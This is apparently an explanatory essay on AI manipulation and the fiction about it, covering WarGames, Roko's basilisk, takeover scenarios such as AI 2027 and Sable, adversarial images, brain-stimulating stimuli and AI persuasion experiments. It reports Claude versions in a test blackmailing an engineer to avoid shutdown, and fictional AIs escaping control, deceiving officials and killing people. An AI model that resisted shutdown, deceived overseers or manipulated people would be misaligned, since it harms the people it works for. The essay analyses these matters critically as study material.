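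The Entity also imitates a voice, so the film may have made that worry more vivid. But no published record shows that any clause changed after the weekend at Camp David. The order's definition of a powerful model includes one that could escape human control by deception, which resembles the Entity. Researchers had been warning about that for years, however, and the drafters could have taken the idea from them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

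Ronald Reagan's case is better documented. In June 1983 he watched *WarGames*, also at Camp David, the week it came out. A teenager in the film gets into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war, because the machine can't distinguish a game from the real thing. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) reports that Reagan asked military leaders how realistic this was, that they decided it wasn't far-fetched, and that early security measures for government computers followed. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's fuller account in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan put the question to General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

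The directive came after a question, an inquiry and an answer, but this sequence doesn't prove that it depended on the film. In the summer of 1983 young hackers from Milwaukee broke into several computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings. These events could have prompted the directive without the film. Vessey's answer also supported only the part of the plot in which an outsider gets into a military computer. It gave no reason to think that a computer might start a war by mistaking it for a game.

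The film was right about the break-in because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about this weakness since 1967. Reagan was in effect getting expert advice through the film, but he couldn't tell from it which parts came from Ware and which the writers had made up, so he had to ask.

### Fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and later founded LessWrong, objected to discussions of AI that began with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that an author chooses what happens in a story, so the events are not evidence about the real world, however real they feel to the audience.

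The argument is easy to put in terms of probability. Let H be the claim that AI systems will be able to manipulate people at will, and let S be the release of a film in which one does. Bayes's rule gives the odds on H after learning of S:

P(H|S) / P(¬H|S) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(S|H) / P(S|¬H)]

A studio will make the film if it expects to sell tickets, whether or not H is true, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. *WarGames* is a partial exception because Ware's advice made the script more likely to include the telephone link if such links existed.

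Yudkowsky also complained that people who think they have rejected *The Terminator* still start from the film, ask how reality will differ, and don't move far enough away from it. As a result, they never consider possibilities that no film has shown. The Budapest students who dismissed a plot but expected a milder version of it may have been doing this.

A warning can resemble science fiction and still be right. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction. He is right about the logic, but Amodei was also objecting to calls for extreme action without the evidence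 to justify it, and that objection holds whether or not the warnings resemble fiction.

### The AI box, Roko's basilisk and a homemade scissor

Yudkowsky had earlier tried something closer to an experiment, in 2002, when he played an AI locked inside a computer in typed conversations with volunteers who played the gatekeeper. He reported that two of them, both sure beforehand that no AI could persuade them, had agreed to let him out. He withheld the transcripts, so nobody else can check how he did it. Both volunteers also knew that nothing terrible would happen if they let him out.

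In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A future superintelligence, otherwise kind, would want people to have built it sooner.
2. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
3. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, some of them will help.
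4. It therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that punishes them, and anybody who has read this far is now a possible target.

Yudkowsky rejected the fourth step. Once the machine exists, it gains nothing by punishing people. The threat would also work only on someone who could predict such a mind in far more detail than any human can. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

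Even so, Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for five years. The post had mentioned somebody who was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky was afraid that a version of it might work. Somewhat like the officers on Iwo Jima, he didn't believe the message but worried about people who might.

The ban made the idea famous. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014, and stories spread that the forum had panicked. Later accounts found these stories greatly exaggerated, and one regular contributor wrote that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously. Nearly everyone who read about Roko's basilisk was unharmed, unlike the victims of Langford's Parrot, but a few people may have been badly affected. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a small group called the Zizians,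 had been preoccupied with the basilisk and had written that she came to believe hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe.

*Real Life Sort by Controversial* describes another LessWrong user's attempt to create real versions of the irresistibly divisive "scissor statements" in a story by Scott Alexander. The user checked that ChatGPT knew the story, then asked for a guide to writing something similar, with examples. ChatGPT agreed and listed ten subjects, including guns, vaccination and abortion, with a harshly worded opinion on each. The user kept asking for angrier and more personal versions. By the end, in the climate example, the speaker's best friend dismissed climate change over lunch. A separate list for LessWrong readers covered cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and interpretations of quantum mechanics.

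The user found it frightening that this had been so easy, but most commenters didn't find the statements frightening. One noticed that all the political ones took the left-wing side. Another pointed out that the offence came from phrases such as "intellectually lazy" rather than from the positions themselves. The statements were also plainly meant to provoke, unlike the ones in Alexander's story. Some commenters were more bothered that ChatGPT had helped so willingly, when it had been trained to refuse other harmful requests.

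The user then spent an hour trying to sharpen a single statement and reported little improvement. Nobody tested any of the statements on readers who weren't expecting them. The model was probably GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the failure is weak evidence about what a determined group could do with a current system.

### Forecasts told as stories

Some people who worry about AI write stories to explain a forecast. In three of the best-known stories, the machine influences people in quite different ways.

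The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company that builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. Prometheus earns money from online piecework, then from films and inventions. The team uses the money to create news channels, which win the public's trust with good reporting and then start to steer opinion. The channels promote free trade, open borders and cuts in military spending, among other policies, and a single alliance ends up running the world. Humans choose the goals throughout, so Prometheus is a weapon in the sense used for the older stories. Tegmark offers the tale as a starting point for discussion and gives no experimental evidence that the persuasion in it would work.

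*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the darker of its two endings, the company's AI has goals of its own. It focuses on influencing the officials and executives who use it every day, and mostly leaves the public alone. They find it charming and extremely useful, and it exploits their fear of China to win more freedom. Eventually it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress, AI goals and security. None is about persuasion, so the step in which the AI wins people over has much less support than the steps about hardware.

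In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic. Sable pays, tricks or threatens the particular people whose help it needs, without having to convert the public, and later spreads an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say the details are guesses. They compare the situation to an amateur's game against a strong chess engine, in which the amateur can predict that he will lose but not which moves will beat him. They defend the ending much more with a general argument about superior intelligence than with any measurement of how well a machine can influence people.

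Writing a forecast as a story is useful because it forces the author to commit to details. "The AI will manipulate people" is vague, but somebody who writes the scene has to decide whom the AI manipulates, what it knows about them and why their colleagues don't interfere. A critic can then attack the weakest of those decisions. Amodei similarly thinks the abstract argument that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power rests on hidden assumptions, such as that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. He adds that "clean-sounding stories" about AI often turn out to be wrong.

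However, adding detail to a forecast makes it seem more likely when it is actually less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a conference of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. The second estimate should not have been higher, because relations are broken off in every future where both events happen.

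The same arithmetic applies to a long scenario. If it has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 35 per cent chance of happening, though a reader who finds every step plausible will probably feel surer than that. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that many different paths lead to their ending, so it hardly matters if one of them fails. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it also means that the story of Sable adds little support to it, as a reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay would expect.

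### What developers have taken from fiction

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could laugh and hold a spoken conversation. The same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one word on X, "her", evidently to invite comparison with the film *Her*. A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voices the operating system in the film, said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that one of the product's voices sounded "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said that it belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. Altman's post doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers copied anything from the film, or whether he had considered how badly it ends for the hero.

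Stories can also reach language models directly, because the models learn by predicting enormous quantities of text, some of it about machines that turn on their makers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model picks up the idea that powerful AI systems tend to have harmful goals and then behaves accordingly. The paper suggests filtering the training text to remove speculation that AI will be hard to control, which would include Yudkowsky's warnings as well as novels. Amodei lists the influence of science fiction about AI rebellions among several odd ways training could go wrong.

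Anthropic has published the most specific claim. In an earlier test, the company had given its models control of a fictional firm's email, where they could discover that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Some versions of Claude, its AI model, usually tried blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly blame gaps in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model had to act on its own. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

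To test this, they trained models on new stories about AI characters who behave well, few of which involved blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This doesn't prove that hostile stories caused the problem, and Kutasov and colleagues report no test in which they removed those stories. They also got excellent results without fiction, from a small set of conversations in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas.

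Public accounts left out much of that caution. Thubron, in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that the company's announcement on X also attributed the behaviour to internet text about evil AI. Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too."

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It varied how much text about badly behaved or well-behaved AI went into a model's early training, then tested what the model said it would do in a range of situations. The model chose the harmful option 45 per cent of the time without extra text of either kind, 51 per cent with extra text about misbehaving AI, and 9 per cent with extra text about well-behaved AI. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. Hostile text seems to have a real but small effect, at least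 on questions that closely matched the added documents.

Anthropic's claim also prompted Maynard (2026) to classify 169 films in which AI is central to the plot, using an AI model as his research assistant. *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* links 32 per cent of them to dystopian futures and reports that this share has fallen since 1927. Maynard admits that the categories are subjective and that the work isn't of publishable quality. The count also gives each film equal weight, while a language model's training data may contain thousands of articles and jokes about *The Terminator* for every one about a forgotten film with a helpful robot.

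### The technology villains of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the film industry turned against the owners of technology companies. Waxman's *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs* counts six such films and series within a few months. In Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, a whistleblower exposes Facebook under Mark Zuckerberg. Alex Gibney has made a four-hour documentary about Elon Musk, and Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, due in December, is about Sam Altman. Fakti.bg's *How tech billionaires have become Hollywoods new villains* describes an episode of the CBS series *Cupertino* in which an informant urges tighter limits on the most powerful model of a company much like Anthropic.

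The villains in these plots are human, and most of their crimes are ones people commit without AI. *The Social Reckoning* comes closest to depicting an attack on the mind. According to The Straits Times' *Hollywood's fresh take on Big Tech titans*, it shows Facebook's algorithms amplifying hate speech because it keeps people on the site. This is the old idea of controlling what people see, but a company does it instead of a rogue computer.

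Commentators disagree about what effect the films will have. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, thinks they could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire badly on Hollywood. Waxman calls the run of films almost a vendetta, and says technology companies have been taking over Hollywood's business for a decade, so the film-makers are hardly neutral. According to Tiền Phong's *Thế giới phát chán tỷ phú công nghệ độc ác*, the *Guardian* critic Gwilym Mumford thinks technology tycoons no longer make compelling villains, which would limit the damage.

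J.M. Tyree, a professor of cinema, told The Straits Times that popular films reflect the anxieties of their day. If he is right, any link between watching these films and distrusting AI companies will be hard to interpret, because the distrust helped get the films made. Most Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were already worried about AI more than a year before *The Social Reckoning* reached cinemas.

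## Laboratory and medical evidence on signals that affect the brain

Doctors have known for more than a century that flickering light can cause epileptic seizures in a small minority of people, so the basilisk of fiction has at least one real, though much weaker, counterpart. More recently, researchers have used AI models to design pictures and choose sentences that alter what people see or how their brains respond. These effects occur in more people than the seizures do, but the researchers report no injuries.

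### Photosensitive epilepsy

In an epileptic seizure, large numbers of brain cells fire together abnormally. Flashing lights and some patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. According to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, a review of safety rules, these people have hyperexcitable brains, and a seizure begins only if the light stimulates a critical number of cells in the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. If the abnormal activity spreads further, the person may lose awareness or convulse. Different cells respond to different parts of the view, so sitting further from a screen helps because the flashing area then fills less of the view. In a small 1979 study by Wilkins and colleagues, listed in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, fewer patients reacted to a television as their distance from it increased.

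By the usual estimate, about 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Many more have an abnormal response to flashing lights on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Estimates of that group range from 0.3 to 8 per cent of the population. Age explains some of the variation. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* cites rates of 8.9 per cent in healthy children and 0.5 per cent in healthy men. Most people with the abnormal response never have a seizure. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* reports that, even in patients who do have seizures, careful doctors can produce the response repeatedly without causing a convulsion.

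*Reflex Epilepsy* lists sounds, smells and tastes as triggers for seizures, as well as light. Music sets off seizures in perhaps one person in ten million, and a few people have them while reading, often starting with a jerk of the jaw. A very few have seizures when they do mental arithmetic or plan a move in a game. These seizures triggered by thinking are the closest medical parallel to Cherniak's story of a thought that puts people into a coma, but the same thoughts are harmless to people without the condition.

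### The Pokémon broadcast

On the evening of 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* shown across Japan included scenes with flashing lights. Ambulances soon took children to hospital. Most recovered quickly, and nobody died. The broadcaster took the series off the air for four months.

*Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. Other accounts give 685 as the number of people who went to hospital, and by one later count about 560 of them had definitely had a seizure. It was the first seizure for 76 per cent of the hospital cases, so most families had no reason to keep the child away from the screen. Researchers followed 103 of the patients for three years, and most had no more seizures.

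About 12,000 other children reported milder symptoms such as headaches, dizziness and nausea. The usual estimate of the audience is 4.6 million households, so the number of individual viewers is uncertain. The table shows the rates assuming one or two viewers per household.

| | 4.6 million viewers | 9.2 million viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 685 hospital cases | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 13,400 |
| 12,000 with milder symptoms | 1 in 380 | 1 in 770 |
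| A signal that fells everyone | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 |

A broadcast like the one in "Plaything", which apparently knocks out the whole human race, would therefore have to be at least 6,700 times as effective as the worst real case on record. The *Pokémon* episode probably did not affect most of the viewers who were vulnerable to it. If 1 in 4,000 people has photosensitive epilepsy, an audience of this size would include between 1,150 and 2,300 people with the condition, well above the number who went to hospital. The true number of viewers with the condition was probably higher still, because so many viewers were children.

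Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in the *Southern Medical Journal* in 2001 that most of the 12,000 had mass psychogenic illness, in which symptoms spread through a group because people are anxious and expect to fall ill. The symptoms are real, but no poison, germ or flash of light causes them directly. They pointed out that photosensitive epilepsy could explain only a tiny fraction of the cases, that the milder symptoms looked more like anxiety than seizures, and that alarming news reports had appeared before anybody counted the milder cases. By then, children had heard about the incident from television, parents and classmates.

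This is probably right for many of the children, but it can't be right for all. Flicker can also cause migraines and disturb vision without causing a seizure, and some news programmes replayed the dangerous scene the same evening. A child with a headache who is asked about a cartoon may also blame the cartoon for it. Nobody can now determine how many of the 12,000 cases each explanation accounts for.

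If Radford and Bartholomew are right, the news made more people ill than the flashing did, though less severely. Something similar seems to have happened around 2020, when neurologists in several countries saw a sudden increase in teenagers with tic-like movements and outbursts. Some patients closely copied people they had watched on TikTok or YouTube. Stress, isolation and existing anxiety probably mattered too, and most viewers of the same videos developed no symptoms. In both cases the harm spread through what people believed and noticed about their own bodies, so these outbreaks resemble Dawkins's memes more than Langford's Parrot.

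### Deliberate attacks and safety rules

People have used flashing images to attack strangers. In 2008 somebody posted them on an American epilepsy charity's forum. In December 2016 a man sent one on Twitter to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written about his own epilepsy, with a message saying he deserved a seizure. Eichenwald had a seizure, and a Texas grand jury charged the sender with assault with a deadly weapon. In 2020 online abusers sent flashing images to supporters of a British epilepsy charity, including Zach Eagling, a young boy with epilepsy who was raising money for the charity.

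His case led to a campaign for a new law. Section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024, makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send flashing images electronically in order to harm someone with epilepsy. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The police in "Blit" had no such law. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulative AI, this offence requires intent, so it covers only deliberate attacks. All the known attackers were people, and they used ordinary picture files.

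In the 1990s, Britain and Japan drew up broadcasting guidelines to prevent seizures, Britain after a television commercial caused them in three viewers in 1993 and Japan after the *Pokémon* broadcast. Broadcasters can now check a programme before it airs with software that flags risky sequences. The software can do this without analysing what the scene is about, because the danger lies in measurable properties of the light and patterns.

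*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged nine and ten, who had prolonged absence seizures (lapses of awareness without convulsions) caused by a light-up pen popular with children. Both responded well to treatment. Gasparini and colleagues argue that existing rules for games and broadcasts don't adequately cover cheap consumer lights.

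### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. In a famous example, people see a panda and the program labels it a gibbon. The simplest kind of classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each number xᵢ in the picture by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score for "gibbon". An attacker who changes every number by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, raises it by

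ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too faint to notice can add up to a large change in score. Random changes of the same strength mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about the same size, random changes typically move the score about 1/388 as much, since 388 is the square root of 150,528. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like this one for the attack to work.

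An attacker cannot look up the weights of a human brain, but an image that fools one program often fools another that the attacker has never seen. Researchers wondered whether such images might also fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed changes to pictures that would fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbages. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of scrambled patterns. For comparison, the researchers also turned the changes upside down before adding them to pictures, which left the changes just as strong but made them almost useless against the networks.

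In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 did worse than on the upside-down versions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for the upside-down versions. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more than half the time, so the changes influenced which answer people gave and didn't just make the picture harder to recognise.

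Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered pictures generally didn't fool people with unlimited time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for about 50 people, the error rate was still 13.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the controls. They acknowledge that the fairly heavy changes to the pictures may have hidden useful parts of the animals.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes and a different task. In each of three experiments, about 390 people looked at two slightly different versions of a picture for as long as they wanted. They chose the version that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. No colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, changed by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3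 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest changes in one experiment, people chose that version 52 per cent of the time, while a network that had played no part in designing the changes chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

A score of 52 per cent means two more choices in every hundred than chance would produce, in a task where people have to choose even if they see no difference. When people were shown one altered picture and asked what it was, they made few mistakes, and nobody mistook an omelette for a cat. Both teams raise the possibility that such changes could make a politician's photograph look less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a tiny bias could add up over a large population. Neither team tested this, and the changes may not affect impressions of trustworthiness at all.

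Between the two, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) published a sceptical paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and often seemed to be guessing from simple features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped to near chance. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues answer part of this criticism, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, but they don't show that people and networks see alike in general.

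*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much stronger effects in the same year. The researchers designed their image changes with networks trained to resist adversarial images. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal when the changes were designed only to disrupt. When the changes were aimed at one particular wrong animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The disruption was about as strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Changes designed with ordinary networks had hardly any effect.

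The people in these experiments may have been describing the pictures accurately rather than being fooled. Gaziv and colleagues allowed a total change of up to 30, on a scale where the greatest possible distance between two pictures is about 388 and two ordinary photographs are about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 alters each colour value by 7.7 per cent of its full range, or about 20 steps out of 255. That is enough for a good network to add a faint beak and feathers to a picture of a dog, so a person who answers "bird" may simply be reporting what the picture now shows. The heavier changes used by Elsayed and colleagues were much less effective, so the quality of the network matters as well as the size of the change. But on this reading, a better network is better at editing pictures, and its effect on people's answers doesn't depend on a flaw in the brain.

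*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) tested whether people would disagree about images on the borderline between two of a network's categories. It reports that a limited number of answers from one person is enough to adjust the network to how that person sees such images. This could make the images more effective on a chosen viewer, but presumably less effective on everyone else.

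### Pictures and sentences designed to change brain activity

Other researchers skip the question of what people see and aim directly at the brain cells. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published an experiment on V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, in macaque monkeys. The method has four steps:

1. Show the monkey hundreds of ordinary pictures and record how strongly cells at each implanted electrode respond.
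2. Fit an artificial network to those recordings, so that it predicts the response to a new picture.
3. Have a computer adjust a picture until the predicted response is as high as possible.
4. Show the monkey the result and check the prediction.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which appears to reuse the same recordings, reports using 640 ordinary pictures and three monkeys. The designed pictures, which looked like abstract textures, typically raised the chosen cells' activity about 39 per cent above their highest response to an ordinary picture. The team also had some success in raising activity at one electrode while keeping it low at the others.

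The same approach works with language. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people while they read 1,000 sentences. They then trained a model based on GPT-2 to predict the response of the language network, the brain areas that respond to language. They searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and tested them on three new people. Compared with the original 1,000, the sentences chosen to drive the network produced a response about 86 per cent higher, and those chosen to suppress it produced a response about 98 per cent lower.

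One sentence that raised the network's response was "Buy sell signals remains a particular", and one that lowered it was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended largely on how well formed a sentence was and how surprising its words were. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the reader gives it before seeing it. A word with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. The network seems to respond most strongly to odd sentences that still look like language, so a high response may only mean that the reader is struggling to work out what the sentence means.

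Later studies, from 2025 and 2026, are more precise. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, in three macaques. They made almost invisible changes to ordinary photographs. At one electrode, natural pictures had produced between 54 and 294 electrical pulses a second, and the altered ones averaged 514. Across the broader experiments, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unwanted changes at other electrodes. In one demonstration, the team made a group of cells reproduce the pattern of the MIT logo, column by column.

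The researchers did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this brain area may go with much the same perception, because changes that look slight to a person have large effects on the cells. If so, the brain can respond strongly even when the experience barely changes.

Other studies have tested human volunteers. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* and *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) both report that pictures chosen or made with a model raised activity in the intended visual areas. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) also targeted the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Their designed pictures changed its activity as predicted in people whose brain data had not been used to build the model. Using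 recordings from eight people, they found that the pictures predicted to work best for one person resembled each other more than they resembled those predicted to work best for someone else. For the brain area that responds to faces, two people's pictures were full of young children, while another's mostly showed groups of adults.

*MindPilot* (2026) comes closest to Sharon Apple, the fictional singer who adjusts her performance to the crowd's reactions. The system generates pictures, scores each by how closely the associated EEG pattern matches a target, and uses the best ones to make the next batch. A network predicts the EEG for part of this loop, so the system doesn't have to test every picture on a person. An EEG records the combined activity of large numbers of brain cells through the skull, which gives far less detail than electrodes inside a monkey's brain.

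### From a brain response to a belief

Everything a person sees or reads changes the brain, and a photograph of a face raises activity in the face area whoever took it. A headline about any of these studies could truthfully say that AI can control brain activity with pictures, but ordinary photographs can do so too. The new methods make the change larger, more precise or easier to plan. None of the experiments measured whether the change led participants to believe something, want something or obey someone.

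A scan showing more activity in the amygdala doesn't reveal whether a person is afraid, because the amygdala also responds to happy faces, food and anything new. To learn what people feel, researchers would have to ask them or watch what they do afterwards. Similarly, weak activity in the language network doesn't mean that a reader failed to understand a sentence. The network responded weakly to "We were sitting on the couch", which readers understood perfectly well.

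Activating selected brain cells with a picture is different from disabling the viewer. In a photosensitive seizure, the abnormal activity spreads well beyond the cells that the light first stimulated, whereas the designed pictures strongly activated selected cells and had little effect on most of their neighbours. In the 2025 experiments, the monkeys saw each picture dozens of times and had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen to earn water, which they could hardly have done if the pictures had incapacitated them.

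### Whether a basilisk could still exist

No one has found a basilisk, but that doesn't prove none exists. A picture made of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, is one of about 10^362,507 possible pictures. People have seen almost none of these, and a random search could never cover them. Searching with a model is far more efficient, but so far researchers have used it to change perception or selected brain responses, and no ethics board would let them try to cause collapse.

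Small studies can also miss rare harms. By a standard statistical rule, if something injures nobody in a group of n people, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For the 119 people in the 2023 study, that is 1 in 40. A group of 389, the size of one of the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, has about a nine in ten chance of including nobody with photosensitive epilepsy. These experiments could easily miss a picture that harmed 1 person in 4,000, but not one that harmed most viewers.

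The strongest evidence against a universal basilisk is that the precise methods transfer poorly. Gaziv and colleagues used their 2025 model to search for one fixed change that would raise the chosen cells' activity when added to any picture, but the model predicted no net effect. They had to design a new change for each photograph, after fitting the model to electrode recordings of that particular animal's responses to more than 10,000 pictures. Even then, the effects were smaller than the model predicted. A stencil like Langford's would have to work on strangers, at any angle and against any wall. Coarser effects do transfer between people, as the amygdala and language experiments show, but those are changes in average activity, and nobody found them dangerous.

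Better models might narrow that gap. The flaw in the visual system might also be missing from present models, in which case searching them would never find it. A hostile AI would then have to test pictures on real people to learn which did damage. Hospitals would probably notice the first injuries, as they did within hours in Japan in 1997, and broadcasters and websites could then start blocking the pictures.

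## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

Persuasion by conversation is much easier to test than the effects of a dangerous picture, because a ten-minute argument about tax or immigration is unlikely to harm anyone. Researchers have therefore run controlled experiments with tens of thousands of volunteers.

### How the experiments work

Most of them follow the same steps:

1. Volunteers rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100.
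2. A computer assigns each of them at random either to an AI model with instructions to persuade them or to a control group. The control group may chat with a model about something unrelated, or just read some arguments.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. In the better studies, the researchers ask once more, weeks or months later.

The effect is the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group. The control group is necessary because people often give a different rating the second time, even when nothing has tried to persuade them. If ratings rise by 12 points in the persuaded group and 2 in the control group, the effect of the conversation is 10 points.

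An average shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. Suppose three groups of ten people rate a statement, and a rating above 50 counts as support.

| | Before | After | Average shift | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | All ten at 20 | All ten at 30 | 10 points | None |
| Group B | All ten at 45 | All ten at 55 | 10 points | All ten |
| Group C | Nine at 20, one at 0 | Nine at 20, one at 100 | 10 points | One |

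A referendum would show a landslide in Group B and almost no effect in the other two groups. Group C contains total conversion of the kind shown in films, but this cannot be seen in the average.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported the largest set of these experiments. Across three studies, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A typical conversation had seven exchanges and took nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers also compared factors that might make a model more persuasive.

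| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model to choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same, for companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

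The first row describes a logarithmic relationship. If a model trained with computing power C₀ has an effect of E₀, the predicted effect with computing power C is

E₀ + 1.59 × log₁₀(C / C₀).

A hundredfold increase therefore adds only about 3.2 points. The pattern was clear among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. It was too weak to detect among the companies' own products, probably because each company then trains its models further in its own way. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one was much more persuasive.

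Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of later training, or post-training, aimed at persuasion. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real listeners, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a group with little money could probably do the same. The company in "Sort by Controversial" never collected this kind of feedback from real listeners.

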